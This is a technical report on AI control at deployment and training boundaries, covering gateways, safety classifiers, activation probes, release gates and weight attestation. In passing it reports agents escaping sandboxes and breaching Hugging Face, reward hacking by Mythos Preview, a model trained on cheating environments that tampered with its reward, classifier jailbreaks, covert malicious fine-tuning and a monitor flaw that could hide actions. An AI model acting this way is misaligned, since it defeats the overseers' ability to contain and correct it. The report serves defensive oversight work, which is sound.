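PayPal is only one company, but Ansari surveys what the large providers offer and sorts twenty mechanisms into monitoring (six), verification (seven) and enforcement (seven). Ansari rates each mechanism from 1 to 4. A 1 means that a major provider already runs a commercial system the mechanism could build on, a 2 that it needs two or three years of integration, a 3 that important components are missing, and a 4 that it exists only as an idea. The ratings are based on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with a lighter survey of Amazon. Where sources disagree, Ansari takes the more cautious rating.

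Fifteen mechanisms score a 1, including all seven for enforcement: access control, output filtering, geographic restriction, rate limits, rules for agents' actions, isolated environments for tools, and an off-switch. Of the five that don't, three would use cryptography or hardware to prove how a model produced an answer.

A rating of 1 means only that the components are on the market, and it leaves open whether a control built from them would satisfy a regulator. The four companies' output filters, for example, work differently. Amazon sells a filter that customers configure, Anthropic filters on its own servers, Google lets customers set thresholds by type of harm, and OpenAI provides a free moderation service that works only if the customer's software calls it.

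To check the ratings, a second person scored seven of the mechanisms, chosen at random. The two raters agreed on five. The second rater was one step more cautious on the other two, which were signing tool calls and monitoring a model's written reasoning. If Ansari had adopted those scores, the fifteen would have become thirteen. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.74 when near misses received partial credit and 0.53 when they did not. With only seven items, one more disagreement would have changed either figure substantially, and Ansari warns against relying on them.

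The ratings apply to the opponents that each mechanism was built for. Ansari therefore also judges every mechanism against opponents in four roles at three levels of capability. These are the numbers of mechanisms, out of twenty, that count as adequate against users and deployers:

| Opponent | Low capability | Medium capability | High capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| Deployer | 9 | 2 | 0 |

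Proxy controls lose value when the deployer is a state that runs a model on its own machines, because its requests never pass through anyone else's gateway. Three mechanisms still have partial value in that case: attestation, signed tool calls, and rate limits on whatever the state still needs from a commercial platform.

By retraining a model, a fine-tuner can remove refusals that the developer trained into the weights, so Ansari rates output filtering as inadequate against a fine-tuner of medium capability. But retraining does not remove a separate filter in front of the model, and Ansari deliberately leaves such outside controls out of these scores. The bank has its own proxy and got its fine-tuned weights from a supplier, so it is better protected against that supplier than the scores suggest.

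### One model under two names

The largest public example of control at the boundary began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released a single model as two products, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted partners who defend important software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report published with the release, states that Fable 5 has "the same underlying model weights as Mythos 5" with additional safeguards. Both products cost the same per token.

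The main safeguards are classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). Anthropic explained at the launch that when a classifier finds such a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5, and the user is told about the switch. In terms of the bank's request path, the classifier supplies a routing decision. Anthropic also planned a third combination for life scientists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cybersecurity safeguards on.

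The classifiers greatly limited what users could get from the model. In cybersecurity tests, Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, scored far higher. The classifiers did not make the weights any less capable. The *System Card* concludes that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced people seeking chemical or biological weapons, and the same is true of Fable 5's weights. Anyone who stole them would have the model without its classifiers.

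One safeguard at launch targeted customers who use Fable 5 to develop rival frontier models. According to a passage from the first version of the *System Card*, quoted in Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, Anthropic would make the model less effective for them without telling them, through "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". A proxy can modify a prompt, but steering vectors change the model's activations, which has to be done in the serving software. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights, often extra ones added to the model, so an affected user would no longer have been using quite the same weights as everyone else. Anthropic expected these measures to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. By 11 June it had replaced them with a switch to an Opus model, which is how the other safeguards worked.

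### The suspension of June 2026

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers and left its other models running.

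Americans lost access too, because Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Requests do not include the caller's nationality, and Anthropic had not collected that information in a form it could trust. It therefore refused everyone, a stricter rule that implied the one it had been given and required no information about the caller. Under Schneider's theory, this is the option left to any monitor that cannot enforce a rule exactly.

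In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. An employer such as the bank may already have this information in its personnel files and could pass it to its own proxy. A provider that relied on this information would be trusting the bank to report it accurately.

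The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards, getting it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to demonstrate an exploit. Anthropic disputed the importance of the finding. In its own tests, many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic was defending its own product, and it says the government gave no details of the security concern in its letter, so only one side of the technical argument is public.

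On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. In the meantime Anthropic had trained an improved classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocked more harmless coding and debugging requests. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic says they found both versions extremely strong.

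The documented change was therefore to the safeguards. Anthropic reports no retraining, and the changes it listed in the *System Card* up to 25 June include none. Anthropic did not state outright in its announcement that the weights stayed the same, and customers could not have confirmed this from the model's answers alone. Still, on the available evidence, Anthropic responded to a government's objection to a deployed model by replacing a component at the runtime boundary. Mythos 5 returned first despite lacking the cybersecurity classifiers, which suggests that the decisive control for this version was the list of customers.

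### How well do the classifiers work?

A classifier can miss a harmful request or stop a harmless one. Published figures rarely measure both errors on the same traffic.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes one classifier for inputs and another for outputs, both trained on artificial examples that a language model wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden content. The classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial attack prompts from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computation needed to run the model rose by 23.7 per cent. Its successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), describes a system that examines the question and the answer together, because an answer that looks innocent alone may be harmful as a reply to a particular question. A first stage that needs little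 computation checks all the traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more demanding classifier. This system refused about 0.05 per cent of production traffic and used roughly a fortieth of the computation needed to run the more demanding kind of classifier throughout.

At launch, Fable 5's safeguards came into play in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. The share interrupted by false alarms cannot be higher than that and is probably lower, since some of those sessions were presumably harmful. Anthropic says that an outside tester sent the model harmful single requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known bypass techniques, and that it complied with none. More than 1,000 hours of testing in a public bounty scheme produced no universal jailbreak, meaning a prompt that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, but Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards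 one in a short initial test. These results are good, but they cover only the attempts that people made, and Anthropic itself says that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant.

It also stops some harmless requests on purpose. Anthropic sets the classifiers to react to material that is probably benign as a safety margin, and it made that margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier release. It later narrowed parts of the margin. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced in August that switches to the weaker model on biology questions had fallen by about 85 per cent in Anthropic's tests.

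A classifier can produce fewer false alarms without becoming more accurate if its rule changes to allow some requests that used to count as forbidden or borderline. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the newer model's cybersecurity safeguards produce 60 per cent fewer false alarms, partly because the company now lets users search for vulnerabilities, though still not develop exploits for them. A bank comparing two filters should therefore ask what rule each one enforces, as well as its error rates.

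### One harmful request in ten thousand

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose the bank's proxy handles a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier catches 95 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It flags 95 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged requests is harmful.

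The bank could add a second classifier with the same error rates, whose mistakes are independent of the first one's. It then has a choice between stopping a request only when both classifiers flag it and stopping it when either does:

| Arrangement | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two, and both must flag | about 90 | about 100 | 47% |
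| Two, and either may flag | 99.75 on average | about 19,900 | 0.5% |

Requiring both classifiers to flag a request removes 99 per cent of the false alarms and lets about five more harmful requests through. The second classifier reads only the 10,094 requests that the first one flagged, so it can be slow and use a lot of compute. This is why it makes sense for *Constitutional Classifiers++* to run a classifier that uses little compute before one that uses more.

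A second classifier helps much less if it repeats the first one's mistakes, as classifiers tend to do when they read the same text and learned from similar examples. If the second wrongly confirmed 30 per cent of the first one's false alarms, about 3,000 harmless requests would still be flagged, and only 3 per cent of the remaining alarms would be real. To be useful, the second stage needs information the first lacks, such as the model's answer, the account's history, or the judgement of a person who can telephone the adviser.

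By switching flagged requests to Opus 4.8 instead of refusing them, Anthropic could accept more false alarms than it could with a filter that blocks. Staff might barely notice ten thousand answers from a slightly weaker model, but ten thousand refusals would cause an uproar. The bank has no similar option for a payment, because it must either let the payment through or block it.

A classifier that reads one exchange at a time may also miss an attack spread across several exchanges, so Anthropic began keeping all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including traffic from business customers used to stricter privacy. For Fable 5.1, it announced a replacement that will keep the data in cloud storage that the customer controls.

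### Reading the model's activity

A second stage can get different information from a probe, which reads the model's activations through the serving software. A linear probe, the simplest kind, takes the list $h$ of activations for one token at one layer and turns it into a score:

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

Engineers choose the numbers $w$ and $b$ by showing the model examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless. Another design needs no harmful examples. Ansari points to LatentAudit, a method that measures how far the activations lie from their usual range. If $\mu$ is the average of normal activations and $\Sigma$ describes how they vary, the distance is

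$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)},$$

so that a deviation counts for more in a direction where the activations normally vary little.

The difficulty is combining the scores for thousands of tokens, because averaging them hides a single harmful sentence in a long document. In its work on probes for Gemini, Google found that existing designs performed poorly when inputs changed from short to long, and developed replacements. Google also found that probes worked best when combined with a language model acting as a classifier. This fits the arithmetic above, because the two use different information.

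Ansari calls monitoring of internal activity research-stage and finds no provider that offers it to customers through an API. Providers can still use it themselves, as Google does in Gemini and as the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* does. A bank that rents a closed model has to accept whatever its provider has built. This bank runs its own open-weight model, so it could use a probe in the serving software to compute a score from the model's internal activity and send it to the proxy, which would then hold back the email or refer it to a person. After a new round of fine-tuning, someone would have to retest the probe and probably retrain it.

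### When the proxy fails

The controls fail most obviously when traffic never reaches the proxy. The bank can block routes around the proxy inside its own network, but if the adviser copies the complaint into a chatbot on her own phone, none of the nine steps happens.

When a check stops working, the bank must either block requests or let them through unchecked. PayPal's gateway rejects requests when its control service is down, so a fault in one component can stop AI tools across the company. Letting requests through would keep people working, but anyone who could cause the fault could then bypass the rule. A check can also be skipped when every component works as designed. PayPal inspects prompts for personal data only in use cases whose classification requires it, so prompts in a misclassified use case can go uninspected.

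Streaming makes the output check harder. Chatbots usually show an answer while the model is still writing it, so the adviser may have read half of it before a filter detects a problem. The bank can hold back the whole answer, but then the assistant feels slow. It can also check each piece and cut the answer off when a problem appears, but the earlier pieces stay on the screen. PayPal's default favours speed. Streamed text passes through a component that translates formats and counts tokens, and the service that makes access decisions does not inspect it. Where a data-protection policy covers answers, the gateway handles them as well. The bank can be strict with the email, because nobody needs to watch it being written and the proxy can check the finished text before the tool sends it.

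The proxy may itself be attacked. Sasidharan and colleagues call their gateway a high-value target because it obtains the keys for every provider. LiteLLM is an open-source proxy that many companies use to reach several providers and keep their keys in one place. In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of it on the public index from which Python programmers install software. These versions collected passwords and keys from the machines where they ran.

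An intruder who controls the bank's proxy could approve any caller, read every customer's letter and write log entries that show nothing unusual. The bank can limit the damage by issuing keys that expire quickly, having the email and payments systems check permissions independently, and immediately copying each log entry to a store that the proxy can add to but not edit.

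## What can a boundary control during development and training?

The bank began using its proxy only after two companies had finished training the model. Those companies had their own boundaries, where they could refuse a data file, a training job or a connection to the internet. The bank cannot apply rules at those boundaries now, but its claims about customer records and backdoors depend on what the two companies let through.

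### Before the weights change

The earliest of these boundaries is where data enter the training set. The supplier could filter every file there, rejecting any that contains an account number or comes from an unapproved source. The filter could still miss a customer record that contains no account number, such as a letter about a widow's dispute over her late husband's mortgage. It could also miss a poisoned document, written to give the model hidden behaviour, if the document resembles ordinary correspondence. And a text filter cannot inspect what the open-weight model had already learned, because that reaches the supplier as weights.

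To train on the admitted data, an engineer starts a job on a computing cluster. The cluster's owner can refuse commands to start or change a job, and requests to read the saved weights. For example, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Controls like these stop an outsider from starting a job, but they do not check whether an approved job works as its owner intended. Anthropic found that configuration errors had caused a fraction of its runs to train on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Access controls would not have caught those errors.

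A developer also has many internal routes to its own models, and a control on one route does not cover the others. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on its contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026.

Some providers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains the model on them, and the customer gets an address for calling the new model instead of its weights. The provider can reject the examples, test the new model before releasing it, and apply its usual filters to it. But it may not be able to tell what the examples will teach in combination. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, Halawi and colleagues (2024) taught GPT-4 to answer harmful requests written in a code by using training examples that each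 looked harmless, and inspecting the dataset did not reveal the attack.

### Answers as training data

Distillation, which one of Fable 5's classifiers is meant to detect, turns the answers of one model (the teacher) into training data for another (the student). If $W$ are the teacher's weights and $W'$ the student's, then

$$W' = T(W'_0, D'), \qquad D' = \{(x_i, f_W(x_i))\}.$$

The student's developer needs the answers $f_W(x_i)$, not $W$ itself, and those answers cross the teacher's runtime boundary. The teacher's provider can limit the answers to restrict a training pipeline that it has no other way to reach.

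Suppose the student needs ten million answers and the provider allows each account 1,000 a day. One account would take 27 years, but a thousand accounts would take ten days, so the limit works only if the provider can link the accounts, perhaps through shared payment details or similar questions. A provider can also reveal less in each answer, for example by showing a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. A student usually learns more from worked solutions than from final results.

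These limits are weakest against someone who wants to copy a narrow skill, which may take only a few thousand examples. They can also inconvenience a large customer whose ordinary use looks like collecting training data. The provider cannot observe whether anyone trains on an answer after it is sent, so limits on collection do not establish that a rival's model learned nothing from the teacher model. Likewise, if the bank's supplier bought a dataset that included a closed model's answers, the bank would need the seller's records to find out.

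### How a blocked action can change the weights

Reinforcement learning, or RL, is training by trial and score. One round has four steps:

1. The training software gives the model a task in an environment, which consists of a computer (real or simulated), some tools and a grader.
2. The model acts, for instance by running a program or opening a web page.
3. The grader scores the result. This score is the reward.
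4. The training software adjusts the weights so that actions with high rewards become more likely.

A proxy can block the actions in step 2 just as it blocks a deployed assistant's tool calls, because both cross a boundary. The update in step 4 is a calculation inside the training software, so a proxy can't block it. But blocking an action can affect the update indirectly, because the grader scores whatever happens after the block.

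Suppose that a model has to repair a faulty program. It can work on the program, which succeeds one time in five and so earns an average reward of 0.2, or it can fetch the answer from a website, which always earns 1. Let a single weight $w$ set the probability of fetching,

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w}},$$

and let $w$ start at 0, so that $p$ is one half. A standard training rule changes the weight, on average, by

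$$\Delta w = \eta\, p(1-p)\,(R_{\text{fetch}} - R_{\text{work}}),$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the training step and each $R$ is an average reward. With $\eta = 4$, the first change is simply the difference between the two rewards. The result depends on what the proxy does:

| When the model tries to fetch the answer | Average reward for fetching | Change in $w$ | Chance of fetching next time |
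|---|---|---|---|
| The proxy allows it | 1 | +0.8 | 69% |
| The proxy blocks it and the task ends with a score of zero | 0 | −0.2 | 45% |
| The proxy blocks it and the model goes back to work | 0.2 | 0 | 50% |

Blocking a call doesn't change the weights of the bank's model once it is in use. During RL, the block becomes part of what the model trains on, and it either discourages fetching or has no effect on it, depending on how the grader handles it.

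Training can reinforce fetching if the filter misses some attempts. If blocked attempts score zero and the filter misses 30 per cent, fetching earns 0.3 on average, which is more than honest work earns, so training makes it more common. A better filter can make fetching less common overall, but only the fetches it misses are rewarded, so training may favour methods that are hard to detect. Discarding the blocked runs would not solve this, because the undetected fetches would still be rewarded.

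When Anthropic built a classifier to stop models from escaping their test environments, it modified the version that runs during RL so that training would not reward a model for evading the classifier. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that OpenAI recommends hiding the chain of thought from automated graders for a similar reason. A grader that penalised suspicious reasoning could teach a model to write reasoning that looks innocent, which would make the chain of thought less useful to a monitor.

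### OpenAI's changes in 2026

In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The following month, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

OpenAI now requires stronger isolation at the boundary for any job that runs model-written code. It also arranged its networks so that a break-in at one component would not, by itself, open a route to the internet. Probes check the model's internal activity at every token and refer suspicious cases to larger models, which examine its tool calls and whatever reasoning is available. After a highest-priority alert, OpenAI expects its staff to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The monitoring uses about 20 per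 cent as much computing power as the model activity it covers.

OpenAI changed the reward models, which score a model's outputs during training, to detect and discourage unsafe behaviour across more tasks. It also did more to train models to be honest about what they have done and can do. These measures are meant to change the weights, while isolation limits what a model can reach regardless of its weights.

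In September, a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI stopped RL training and internal use of its frontier models and resumed both on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before resuming, it had teams of agents attack its own research environments. OpenAI had already cut many connections to the internet but had kept some for metrics, logging and authentication services. The agents gained limited internet access through weaknesses in almost every one of these services, as Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports. A proxy may have similar weaknesses, because it also needs services that check identities and store logs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out the policy that followed,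 under which frontier training takes place with no live internet access.

OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from July through its new monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, which would have left time to stop them. But a replay cannot show how agents would behave if they had learned to avoid this monitor. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not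 verified the fixes.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. A safety case is a full argument, with evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that the same rigour will be hard to achieve for AI. The proposed boundary controls include using partly trained models to attack the sandboxes (isolated computing environments), keeping transcripts in storage that nobody can overwrite, and pausing a run automatically after a serious alert. For the training itself, OpenAI recommends cleaning the datasets and adjusting graders to penalise models that exploit flaws in a task.

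### Anthropic's changes in 2026

Anthropic reported in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It concluded that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has added a classifier that blocks an attempted escape before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved its high-risk internal cybersecurity tests into stronger sandboxes.

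Anthropic made most of its changes to training earlier in the year. In February, engineers noticed that the model Mythos Preview had begun writing notes to a "reviewer" whom the task had never mentioned, and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Both were forms of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the task intended. Anthropic discarded three days of RL, returned to weights saved before the behaviour appeared, and changed the environments. A proxy could perhaps have removed the notes from the model's answers, but returning to the earlier weights and training again required access to the training pipeline.

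In April, Anthropic froze its RL environments for about a month. It required owners to test them and let repaired environments back into training only after a new review. This is a form of data admission, because an environment and its grader determine what a model learns from RL. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in its production mix for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. The review had weaknesses, and people sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

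To test how much damage bad environments can do, Anthropic then deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it would tamper with its own reward. The original model and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to that degree. Another language model simulated all the tool calls, and the training concentrated on flawed environments far more than a normal run would, so the experiment does not measure the risk from ordinary training. It supports Anthropic's decision to repair the environments as well as the sandboxes, because a sandbox can stop an escape, but training inside it may still change the weights for the worse if the grader rewards cheating.

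### Testing before release

During an evaluation, test tasks go into the model, its answers and tool calls come out, and the evaluator can confine the tool calls. Anthropic now asks outside testers who work on cybersecurity with reduced safeguards to follow rules for this. By default, the test environment should connect only to the model's API, and the keys should be stored elsewhere. Testers should check this isolation before every evaluation and have the model try to escape under close supervision. They should also confirm that each task can be solved, because a model that cannot complete a task as intended may look for another way. Prompts should use instructions such as "do not access the internet" instead of claims such as "you have no internet access", which may be false.

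Confining a model makes a test safer to run but no more informative. Anthropic later acknowledged that its audits before release had not detected misalignment as severe as the July incidents revealed. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

Cybersecurity evaluators also often work with fewer safeguards than the public product has, to measure what the model can do. Their results describe the weights under those conditions, so the bank would have to test its own combination of weights, serving software and proxy.

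### Linking the data to the weights

Each of these boundaries can produce a log, but a log of admitted files does not prove that a particular set of weights came from those files. A supplier could filter one dataset for the auditors and train on another. The bank's claim about customer records needs evidence that connects the data to the weights through every step.

The easiest way to do this is to sign a record of each training step, with fingerprints of the input data, code and weights and of the output weights. Each step's output weights must match the next step's input weights, so the supplier's records would form a chain from the open-weight model it downloaded to the file it delivered. A bill of materials lists the parent models, datasets and software behind a finished model, and common formats such as CycloneDX have fields for them. If a dataset proves faulty, the bank can use this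 list to quickly find out whether any of its models used it. But a supplier can sign a false statement, because a signature shows only who made the statement and that nobody has altered it since.

Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, propose checking the calculation itself. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals, together with a record of the data used in each interval. A verifier then repeats some of the intervals and accepts interval $i$ if

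$$\lVert T(W_i, D_i) - W_{i+1} \rVert \le \delta.$$

The tolerance $\delta$ allows for small differences between chips performing the same calculation, but it also allows small errors in a forged proof. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang et al., 2023) showed how to forge proofs with little computation. Genuine proofs also take up a lot of storage. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, so a thousand saved copies would need 140 terabytes. The verifier also needs the training data, which the supplier may not want to share.

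*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) uses the fact that a model briefly fits the examples it has just processed unusually well. If the saved weights show no such effect for the declared examples, the developer probably did not train on them. This method caught every attack then known on proof-of-learning. But it is better at finding declared data that the developer did not use than small amounts of undeclared data, and the bank's claim is about undeclared data. Repeating randomly chosen training intervals helps little unless the verifier repeats most of them. If customer records went into one interval out of a thousand, a verifier who repeats 20 has a 2 per cent chance of picking it, and would have to repeat 950 for a 95 per cent chance.

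Two proposals address other parts of the problem. *Verde* (Arun and colleagues, 2025) has several contractors run the same job with software that fixes the order of the arithmetic, so that honest results match exactly. If the results differ, a referee finds where they diverge and recomputes only the disputed operation. The client is protected as long as one contractor is honest, but somebody has to pay for at least two runs. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) uses trusted hardware and public logs to document a training pipeline while keeping its data confidential. It could help establish which files went in, but someone would still have to check whether those files contained customer records.

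In 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced assessors from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, who will work inside the company. Apollo is sending six people for four months, and one of the claims they will assess is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. They will have access to selected models and saved weights, relevant training data and records of interventions in training, none of which a proxy could supply. OpenAI may ask them to leave confidential evidence out of their report, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that the arrangement falls short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee.

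### A release gate

The last boundary in development is the release gate, where a finished model either moves into use or stays back. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model advances from research to internal use and from there to the public, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. If the reviewers approve only a name, a gate of this kind has the same weakness as PayPal's registry. The bank could prevent that with the following procedure:

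1. The supplier delivers the model as a fixed set of files, including any small add-on weights that load with it.
2. The evaluator computes a fingerprint of the files and loads those same files for testing.
3. The evaluator signs a record that contains the fingerprint, the serving software and its settings, the safeguards in force, the tests and their results.
4. The gate computes the fingerprint of the files proposed for release and compares it with the one in the record.
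5. If everything matches, the gate copies those files to a store from which the bank's servers load their models and to which nobody else can write.

With $F$ for the proposed files, $C$ for the proposed settings and safeguards, $R$ for the evaluation record and $h$ for the fingerprint function, the gate admits a model only if

$$h(F) = R_h \;\wedge\; C = R_C \;\wedge\; R \text{ has a valid signature} \;\wedge\; R \text{ has a pass for every required test}.$$

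If any part of the check cannot run, the gate fails closed.

Suppose the evaluator finds that the assistant misquotes interest rates. The supplier fine-tunes the model for another hour and sends it back under the same name and version number. The correction may be harmless, but the fingerprint no longer matches, so the gate blocks the new file until someone has tested it. The gate would also block a version that the bank had compressed to save memory. Repeating every test after every small change would be expensive, so the bank could set a shorter list of tests for minor changes, provided that the new record identifies the new file and lists the tests the evaluator skipped.

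The gate works only if there is no other way into the store, and it does not improve the tests. A gate that relied on Anthropic's pre-release audits would have let through the models involved in the July incidents.

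## Can a proxy establish which weights are answering?

The release gate controls which files reach the bank's servers. Once the assistant is in use, the auditors will want evidence that those files are producing the answers. Every request through the proxy contains a model name, and replies usually do too, but neither name is evidence. The software that answers also writes the name in the reply, and it can copy the one in the request. *Ventor-QTest* (2026), a proposal for auditing hosted models, lists this as one way a vendor can misreport what it runs.

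Asking the model doesn't settle the matter either. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked four open-weight models identity questions, 500 times each. The models could often name their family or developer, but they answered direct questions about their size or numerical precision correctly less than 5 per cent of the time. Models made by other companies generally claimed to be Meta's LLaMA when a hidden instruction told them to.

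How much better the bank can do depends on who runs the model. Our bank has the files and the machines, so it mainly has to guard against mistakes, intruders and its own administrators. A bank that calls somebody else's service has neither, and the service may save money by running a cheaper model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined "shadow APIs", which resell access to leading models without documenting where the answers come from. It found 17 such services used in 187 research papers. It tested 24 endpoints, each advertised as a particular model, at three of the services, and the answers from 11 pointed to a different model. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84 per cent through Google's own service and about 37 per cent through the resellers.

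### Hashing and signing the files

A cryptographic hash, which earlier sections called a fingerprint, is a short string computed from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, a change to a single weight gives an unrelated one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. The Open Source Security Foundation, or OpenSSF, publishes a specification for using hashes to sign models:

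1. The signer computes the hash of every file in the model's folder and lists the results in a manifest.
2. The signer signs the manifest with a private key, so that one signature covers all the files.
3. The signature travels as a separate file, which leaves the model itself unchanged.
4. The recipient recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest, and checks that the signature belongs to the expected signer.

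IBM, for example, tells users of its Granite models to confirm that nobody has added, removed or modified any files, and then to verify that a particular IBM address signed them. According to HiddenLayer, a security company that helped to develop the standard, Nvidia's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting it. A machine that reads one gigabyte per second can hash a 140-gigabyte model for this check in under two and a half minutes.

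A valid signature establishes that when the bank checked the files on the disk, they were the ones the signer had signed. The bank has to trust the signer to protect the key and trust the machine that runs the check. The method fails if somebody swaps a file after the check but before the weights are loaded, so the serving software should compute the hash as it loads them. It also fails if the software loads add-on weights that are not in the manifest.

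When the model runs on a remote service, the bank can hash the copy it downloaded but not the one in the host's memory. The host could put the correct hash in every reply and still answer with another model, because a hash is text that anyone can copy.

### Attesting the loaded model

Hardware attestation ties the hash to a running machine. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that keeps a program and its data out of reach of whoever owns the machine. A typical exchange has four steps:

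1. The proxy sends a random number to the server.
2. The hardware hashes the serving software as it starts, and that software hashes the weights as it loads them.
3. The chip signs both hashes, the random number and the public key of the server's encrypted connection, using a signing key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
4. The proxy checks the signature, compares the hashes with the approved ones, and sends requests only over that connection.

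The random number stops the host from reusing an old statement. Including the connection's key stops the host from attesting one machine and answering from another. A proxy can then enforce the rule that only the approved version answers. It does so by refusing to send requests anywhere else, but it relies on evidence from the chip.

Cai and colleagues write that attestation moves the bank's trust from the operator's honesty to the hardware manufacturer's integrity. The bank also has to trust the serving software, because a program could load the approved weights, report their hash correctly, and then forward every request to a cheaper model. A hash of the program helps only if somebody has inspected the program, which is one reason Cai and colleagues want the software to be open source. A flaw in the chip or a stolen signing key would let an attacker produce false attestations that pass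 every check. Ansari lists subverted attestation among the threats from a hostile deployer.

Attestation adds little to running costs. Cai and colleagues served an 8-billion-weight Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip, with and without the protected mode. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protected mode lowered output by about 3 per cent, from 971 to 943 tokens per second. With a single request, it lowered output by 15 per cent. The slowdown may differ for models that run across many chips. The larger obstacle in 2025 was that hosts had to own suitable hardware and agree to offer attestation.

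For a closed model, the provider also normally publishes no hash for the bank to compare. Attestation can still show that the file matches last month's, or one that an outside evaluator tested.

### Comparing the answers

If the host offers no attestation, the bank can compare the service's answers with those of a copy it trusts. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. They send the same prompts to the service and to a reference copy, with the randomness in word choice switched on, and collect several answers to each. For two answers $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt, let $k(y,y')$ be the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test then estimates

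$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}\,k(P,P) + \mathbb{E}\,k(Q,Q) - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(P,Q),$$

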